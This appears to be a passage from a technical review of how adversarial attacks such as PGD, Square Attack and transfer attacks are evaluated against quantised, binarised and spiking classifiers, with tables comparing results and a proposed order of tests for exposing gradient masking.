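The rounding procedure, the Sparse Dynamic Attack and the retiming attack all use the gradient to propose changes and then run the real network on a valid input. Running the network is useful on a grid because the smallest permitted change may be too large for the gradient to predict its effect. The rounding procedure uses the result to decide how many values to change, and the Sparse Dynamic Attack uses it to accept and undo flips. The retiming attack calculates its next gradient from the valid recording but never rejects a bad step. It also returns the last recording of the run, so it may miss an earlier success.

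The retiming attack gives the most direct evidence that the real evaluation matters. When Yu and colleagues ran the network on the blurred recording during the search, and made valid moves only at the end, the success rate with 4,000 moves fell from 98.9% to 88.6%. With event counts and shifts of up to three slots, it fell from 85.0% to 63.0%.

But testing flips with real evaluations can't make up for a poor choice of which flips to test. Lun and colleagues ran the Sparse Dynamic Attack on CIFAR10-DVS with several ways of calculating the gradient, leaving the checks and the removal step in place. Using fewer than 800 flips, the attack succeeded 82% of the time with their own surrogate and 78% with the surrogate used in training, but only 34% with gradients based on average firing rates. In every case the attack used finite differences to reject harmful flips, but it could test only the flips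 that the gradient ranked highly.

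## Which attacks find more, at what cost and at which precision

Researchers have mostly tested these methods on different networks, with different bounds and amounts of computation, so their results are hard to rank. Gupta and Ajanthan, however, ran several attacks on the same binarised networks. The table gives the networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 under each attack at a bound of 8/255. All PGD runs took 20 steps of 2/255, and a dash means the paper gives no result.

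| Attack | ResNet-18, binary weights | ResNet-18, binary weights and activations | VGG-16, binary weights | VGG-16, binary weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with cross-entropy, 1 start | 26.98% | 8.57% | 47.32% | 78.01% |
| PGD with cross-entropy, 20 starts | 17.91% | 1.94% | 38.49% | 59.26% |
| PGD with DLR | 0.00% | 4.57% | – | – |
| Auto-PGD with DLR | 0.00% | 6.32% | 8.23% | 0.38% |
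| DeepFool | – | 18.92% | – | 12.12% |
| Brendel and Bethge's attack | – | 0.81% | – | 0.10% |
| Square Attack | 0.41% | 21.45% | 1.98% | 16.67% |
| PGD with scaled scores (Jacobian rule) | 0.00% | 0.03% | 0.00% | 0.01% |

The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss does not depend on the scale of the scores. Brendel and Bethge's attack starts from a misclassified image and follows the decision boundary towards the original image.

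### Why PGD fails on binarised networks

On the ResNet-18 with binary weights, replacing cross-entropy with DLR lowered accuracy from 26.98% to 0.00% with the same step size and number of steps. Twenty gradient steps from one random start could therefore reach an adversarial input for every image. Separate pockets and the fixed step size cannot have been the main obstacle on this network, so the best remaining explanation is a saturated loss.

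This fits Gupta and Ajanthan's finding that some entries in this network's gradients were zero, which cut the average length of the sign vector from 55.4 to 43.9. If all the zeros came from images whose gradient was entirely zero, those images would make up about 21% of the total. That is only a rough match for the 29% of correctly classified images on which PGD failed, and the zeros could also be spread over more images.

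Because PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, counting the images whose gradient is exactly zero is a better check than averaging the size of the error signal. The average would not have revealed the problem, since it was 0.006 on this network and 0.009 on the full-precision ResNet-18, which PGD reduced to 0%.

Small gradients matter in the Euclidean version of PGD, which Gupta and Ajanthan define as using the gradient itself instead of its signs. On a DenseNet-121 with binary weights and activations, this version left 48.37% accuracy, while the sign version left 0.81% under its own bound. Scaling the network's scores lowered the Euclidean result to 3.72%. Scaling doesn't change the network's decisions, so about 45 percentage points of the apparent robustness were false.

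On the fully binarised ResNet-18, DLR left 4.57% accuracy and scaling left 0.03%. Both attacks used the same straight-through gradient and the same steps, so a poor surrogate or separate pockets can't explain most of this difference. The direction that DLR follows may explain it. Let $z_1$ be the score of the true class, $z_2$ and $z_3$ the next two scores, and $r = (z_1 - z_2)/(z_1 - z_3)$. Differentiating the loss gives

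$$(z_1 - z_3)\,\nabla_x \mathrm{DLR} = -(1 - r)\,\nabla_x z_1 + \nabla_x z_2 - r\,\nabla_x z_3$$

For scores of 120, 0 and -40, $r$ is 0.75. The attack gives a weight of 1 to raising the second class, 0.75 to lowering the third and only 0.25 to lowering the true class. If the second and third scores are nearly equal, the attack mostly pushes the scores of two wrong classes apart. Scaled cross-entropy always gives the true class as much weight as all the other classes combined. A PGD run with the plain difference $z_2 - z_1$ as its loss would test this explanation with little compute.

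Results on the fully binarised VGG-16 also suggest that the cross-entropy loss weakens PGD. DeepFool, Auto-PGD with DLR, and Brendel and Bethge's attack search in very different ways, but none of them used cross-entropy, and all three reduced accuracy far below the 78.01% that PGD left. Avoiding cross-entropy is not enough to make an attack strong, however, since DeepFool did worse than plain PGD on the fully binarised ResNet-18.

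Scaling had a similar effect on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. With half the bound and half the steps, plain PGD reduced the accuracy of five networks with binary weights to between 1.44% and 25.71%. PGD with the better scaling rule for each network reduced it to at most 2.33%.

There is also some independent support. On Bernhard and colleagues' fully binary CIFAR-10 network, Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses a score difference, did far better than a gradient attack with cross-entropy, though it could also make larger changes. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, changing how PGD moves by adding momentum did not make up for a faulty loss or remove the masking on a 20-layer ResNet. With cross-entropy, the momentum version left 16% accuracy on one such network even when it could replace the whole image.

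To separate the causes, a researcher could run PGD from the same starting points with cross-entropy in 32-bit arithmetic, with cross-entropy in 64-bit arithmetic, and with scaled scores. When the scores differ by up to about 37, 64-bit arithmetic keeps the terms that 32-bit arithmetic drops, without changing how the loss weighs the rival classes. Images on which only the 64-bit run succeeds would show the effect of numerical truncation, and images that need scaling would show the effect of a different direction. Repeating the runs with several surrogates would show how much the results depend on the backward pass.

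Suppose a search finds an adversarial input that no gradient run reached. To test whether it lies in a separate pocket, a researcher could start PGD at increasing distances from it and record the distance at which PGD stops finding any adversarial input. This would measure the basin of attraction directly.

### Search against gradients at equal cost

Scaled PGD beat Square Attack on every binarised network in the table, but the ranking of Square Attack against other gradient attacks varies. On the fully binarised VGG-16, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 16.67%, while 20 runs of plain PGD reduced it only to 59.26%. On the fully binarised ResNet-18, the PGD runs were stronger, reducing accuracy to 1.94% compared with 21.45% for Square Attack. Square Attack also beat Auto-PGD with DLR on the VGG-16 with binary weights. Random search is therefore useful when gradients are badly degraded, but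 on these networks it is weaker than a gradient attack that corrects them well.

On networks with adversarial training, where the gradient needs little repair, random search was moderately less effective than PGD. Square Attack left the full-precision ResNet-18 with 54.05% accuracy, and PGD left it with 48.73%. With binary weights, the figures were 46.67% and 41.34%, so the gap was 5.3 points at both precisions.

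Square Attack did much better against networks with binary weights alone than against networks with binary weights and activations. This may be because it rejects proposals that leave the scores unchanged. Such proposals may be common here because Gupta and Ajanthan binarised every layer. Comparing the attack with a version that accepts ties, at the same number of queries, would show how much this rule matters.

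A larger problem is that Gupta and Ajanthan's appendix gives no query limit for Square Attack. They give PGD's settings in full, but for the other attacks they say only that they used the default parameters of Foolbox, an attack library. An accuracy of 21.45% would be a promising result for search if it took a few hundred queries, but a poor one if it took 20,000. They also say Auto-PGD used the same parameters as their other experiments, so it may have had only 20 steps instead of its usual 100.

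Attacks that need no human work are easy to compare at equal compute. A backward pass takes roughly as long as two forward passes, so a PGD step takes about as long as three queries, and 20 steps take about as long as 60. A Square Attack run of 5,000 queries, the setting in AutoAttack, would therefore take as long as about 83 PGD runs. A fair comparison would give PGD 83 restarts or stop Square Attack after 60 queries. Brendel and Bethge's attack also needs such an adjustment, because it took several hours and still left the model slightly more accurate than scaled PGD did.

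Attacks can also succeed on different images. If one attack leaves 10% accuracy and another leaves 20%, together they could leave anything from 0% to 10%, depending on how many images they both fail on. A comparison should therefore record each attack's result on each image and report worst-case accuracy, counting an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack. An attack with a low average success rate is still useful if it succeeds on images where the others fail.

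*Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) tests defences that change a CIFAR-10 classifier's behaviour after training, first with standard AutoAttack and then with a stronger version. The stronger version gives Auto-PGD 200 steps and ten restarts instead of 100 steps and one, and gives Square Attack five restarts. Accuracy barely changed for most of the defences but fell by about 9 points for one called SODEF. SODEF had already shown signs of gradient masking, since RayS, an attack that uses only labels, had beaten the white-box attacks on it.

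Combinatorial search also did worse than a repaired gradient on a small network. Gupta and Ajanthan followed Khalil and colleagues' protocol, using a fully binarised MNIST network with five hidden layers of 100 units. Scaled PGD fooled the network on more images than IProp, which solves one layer at a time, at every perturbation bound they tested. Khalil and colleagues had found the opposite, probably because they compared IProp with a weaker gradient attack.

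A decisive comparison needs a network where attacks using the repaired gradient fail on many images. Scaled PGD failed on only one to three images in 10,000 for the two fully binarised networks above, so search could hardly improve on it. A binarised network with adversarial training would be a better test, as would the network with k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest activations. The attacks should be compared at equal numbers of forward passes per image, perhaps 600, 6,000 and 60,000. If search keeps finding adversarial examples that the gradient attacks miss with the same number of passes, it has an advantage that repairing the gradient can't provide.

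### Eight bits and one bit

At eight bits, the evidence for false robustness is much weaker. In *Stochastic-Shield*, Oendro, de Jong and Maji (2021) attacked 8-bit and 32-bit versions of two CIFAR-10 networks with FGSM and ten-step PGD. The 8-bit versions were about as vulnerable as the 32-bit ones.

Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, ran a more detailed test on networks that read electrical signals from a person's scalp and predict which of four movements the person is imagining. They made 8-bit versions by rounding a trained network, or by fine-tuning it with rounding in place. They compared a direct attack on the 8-bit network with adversarial examples made on the original network. The table shows accuracy for one of these networks, EEGNet, with 20-step PGD, five restarts and a bound of 0.005 on the standardised signal.

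| Network | No attack | Direct PGD | Examples from the 32-bit network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 57.39% | 22.83% | – |
| 8-bit, rounded after training | 57.42% | 22.57% | 22.78% |
| 8-bit, fine-tuned with rounding | 57.45% | 22.52% | 22.70% |

With severe masking, the transferred examples should have done clearly better than the direct attack. Instead, they did slightly worse. Rehman and Shafique summarise the comparison as transfer efficiency,

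$$\mathrm{TE} = \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{transfer}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{direct}}}$$

where each $A$ is an accuracy. For the network rounded after training, this is 34.64/34.85, or 0.994. The gradients of the 8-bit and 32-bit networks had a cosine similarity of 0.998, so the two attacks had almost the same directions to follow.

The rounded networks also ran on a small computer made for such devices. Its predictions on adversarial signals matched the simulation's in 97.84% of cases for EEGNet and 94.98% for a second network. The computer used 32-bit arithmetic where necessary, so the test was not fully 8-bit.

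The result may not extend to larger perturbations. Even at a bound of 0.01, PGD lowered the 32-bit network's accuracy by less than 1 point more than FGSM did, so the loss must have been nearly linear over such short distances, where an approximate gradient is good enough. Rehman and Shafique used only gradient attacks, so they may also have missed adversarial inputs that a search using only the network's outputs would find.

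Measured robustness can be misleading even without masking. In their experiments, EEGNet with 70% of its weights removed kept 24.01% accuracy under attack, more than any other version. But its accuracy without an attack was only 25.96%, about the same as guessing among four classes. Very coarse rounding can damage a network in the same way, so accuracy under attack means little without the accuracy on unaltered inputs.

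*Breaking TinyML* (2026) cites work by Costa and colleagues in which 8-bit networks on small devices resisted some attacks better than full-precision networks did. These attacks used only scores or labels, so a misleading surrogate can't explain the difference. But estimating a slope from points too close together can fail when activations are rounded, as happened with ZOO in Bernhard and colleagues' tests. Repeating the attacks with larger changes between queries would show whether the resistance is real.

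*On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* (2024) tests networks with 1 to 16 bits and reports that fooling quantised networks generally requires larger changes to the image, even with Boundary Attack, which uses only labels and starts from a misclassified image. The study concludes that quantisation provides some robustness. It also explains that running Boundary Attack for fewer iterations leaves larger changes, so the measured distances are upper bounds on the smallest adversarial change. The search may progress more slowly on a quantised network. Running more iterations, or computing the smallest change exactly for a few small networks, would distinguish slow progress from real robustness.

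Whether a network is trained with rounding or rounded afterwards may matter more than the number of bits. In *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2025) ran 20 steps of PGD with a bound of 0.03. Accuracy under attack was 3.21% for the full-precision network, 8.32% for a network rounded after training, and 52.64% for a network trained with rounding. The low accuracy of the network rounded after training suggests that rounding alone does not remove most adversarial inputs. Training with rounding may have hindered PGD by producing larger scores or a less useful surrogate gradient. Running PGD with scaled scores and trying adversarial examples made on the full-precision network would help to test this.

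Another result from the same test also casts doubt on the 52.64%. Adversarial training left the full-precision network with 74.53% accuracy under attack, less than 4 points below its clean accuracy. Gupta and Ajanthan's adversarially trained ResNet-18 kept only 48.73% on CIFAR-10 at almost the same bound. The networks may differ, but the small drop in the first test suggests that its attack was weak.

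Gradient masking does not begin at a particular bit width. Ordinary gradient attacks fooled Bernhard and colleagues' two-bit CIFAR-10 network, and even some of Gupta and Ajanthan's fully binarised networks, on most images. Gupta and Ajanthan expect their scaling to also expose false robustness in networks with more bits, but they tested it only on binary ones. To separate the effect of rounding from that of retraining, a researcher could round one trained network to eight, four, two and one bits without further training, retrain a copy at each precision, and attack all the versions with the same repaired gradients.

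### Transfer across bit widths

Huang and colleagues state in their 2026 survey that adversarial examples from a full-precision model often fool quantised models more successfully than unquantised ones, but they cite other work for this and don't measure it themselves. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantization Aware Attack*, found otherwise on ImageNet. They made examples on one network, the substitute, and tested them on others at a perturbation bound of 16/255. The table shows how often these examples fooled a ResNet-34 at each precision.

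| Substitute | 32 bits | 8 bits | 5 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, 32-bit | 100.0% | 99.2% | 78.8% | 79.6% | 79.6% | 76.7% |
| ResNet-34, 2-bit | 87.3% | 89.0% | 98.1% | 99.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| ResNet-18, 32-bit | 83.3% | 82.1% | 76.8% | 78.0% | 76.8% | 78.2% |
| ResNet-18, 2-bit | 80.8% | 81.0% | 79.5% | 82.8% | 84.8% | 89.2% |

Examples from the 32-bit ResNet-34 worked almost perfectly on its 8-bit version. Success dropped by about 20 points at five bits and hardly changed below that. The networks seem to fall into two groups, one with 32 and eight bits and the other with five or fewer. Rounding that erased the perturbation was probably not the only obstacle, because success should then have kept falling as the levels became coarser. Differences in training could also produce this split, because a network with newly trained weights can have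 quite different gradients.

Measurements of the gradients are consistent with this. Rehman and Shafique's 8-bit networks started from the 32-bit network's weights, and their gradients had a similarity of 0.998 with the original's. *Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique, 2024) compared the gradients of patch attacks, which replace a small part of the image, on image classifiers trained with rounding. The similarity between the 32-bit and 8-bit networks was only 0.28. Retraining probably explains the difference, but this is not proven because the two studies also used different data and attacks.

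An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture often does better with a low-precision substitute model. Averaged over all target precisions, attacks built on a 2-bit ResNet-18 fooled the ResNet-34 on 83.0% of images, compared with 79.2% for attacks built on a 32-bit ResNet-18. When the substitute was a ResNet-34 and the target a ResNet-18, the averages were 93.5% with the 2-bit substitute and 85.7% with the 32-bit one.

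Yang and colleagues' own attack improves on the 2-bit substitute by fine-tuning it for one pass through the training data. The weights keep two bits, but the activations alternate between two bits and full precision. The attack alternates in the same way, so each example has to fool both versions. With a ResNet-56 substitute for CIFAR-10, the average success rate on 11 quantised targets rose from 42.47% with PGD to 81.36%. Binary targets were not consistently harder to fool. The attack fooled an 8-bit AlexNet on 82.49% of images and a 1-bit AlexNet on 79.79%, but for another small architecture it fooled the 8-bit version on 53.96% and the 1-bit version on 77.37%.

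Yang and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the substitute's gradients aligning better with the targets'. On ImageNet, though, the average similarity rose only from 0.118 for a 32-bit substitute to 0.125 for their substitute, which seems too small a change to explain much of the gain. Their other explanation, that the examples disturb a quantised network's internal values more strongly, may matter more.

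Patches often still work on quantised networks because they can change pixels by much more than the usual bounds allow. In the 2024 patch study, a 6 by 6 patch made on a 32-bit ResNet-20 fooled that network on 87.22% of CIFAR-10 images and its 2-bit version on 74.18%. The drop was larger on ImageNet, where the success rate of one type of patch fell from 98.08% on a 32-bit ResNet-34 to 52.25% on a 2-bit one. In the 2025 study by the same researchers, one patch attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded more than 70% of the time at two bits, but the success rate of another attack on VGG-16 fell from 95.71% to 48.90%. The study's claim of success rates above 70% even at two bits therefore doesn't hold for every attack.

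*Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) states that transferred examples can easily break defences that mask gradients. Against a quantised network, their success depends on how closely the attacker's substitute matches the target, so an 8-bit network rounded from a known original is an easy target. If examples fail to transfer to a retrained 2-bit network, the substitute may simply have been a poor match.

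### An order for the tests

Saturation is common on binarised networks and takes little computation to remove, so an evaluation should deal with it first. The evaluator then tests for other causes, keeping every successful attack at each stage and continuing with only the images that have survived.

1. **Scale the scores or change the loss.** If accuracy falls, the loss had saturated or was directing the attack at the wrong class. Scaling with the Jacobian rule adds almost no computing time. Later gradient attacks should keep whichever loss works best.
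2. **Vary the surrogate.** A fall in accuracy now means that the backward pass was misleading. Each surrogate needs another run, but on Schmolli and colleagues' spiking network the extra runs lowered accuracy by about 11 points. A network that rounds only its weights doesn't need this test, because its true derivative is available.
3. **Adapt the step.** Auto-PGD costs the same per step as PGD and detects steps that are too long for the region where the gradient is accurate. If restarts still help, the result depends on the starting point, and some adversarial inputs may lie in separate pockets.
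4. **Search by outputs.** A success where all gradient attacks failed shows that they missed an adversarial input, whatever the reason. The search should make large changes and accept ties, so that plateaus don't stop it. It may need thousands of queries per image.
5. **Transfer from the full-precision network.** If these examples succeed where direct attacks failed, the quantised network's own gradients were misleading. This takes only one attack on the copy and a forward pass on the target, so an evaluator who already has the copy can run it earlier. A failure tells the evaluator little, especially below eight bits.
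6. **Solve exactly where size permits.** On small networks or at small bounds, a complete verifier can settle the images that every attack has failed on, including any whose adversarial inputs lie in isolated pockets.

Running the search only on images for which low-compute tests find no adversarial example saves a great deal of computation. If those tests succeed on 950 of 1,000 images, a search with 5,000 queries per image needs at most 250,000 queries for the remaining 50, instead of up to 5 million for the whole set.

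A researcher could test this order on small quantised networks for which a verifier has already determined whether each image is vulnerable. They would run the first five tests separately on all the vulnerable images and record which images each test misses. That would show which tests find adversarial inputs that the others don't, and whether the most compute-intensive tests are worth running.
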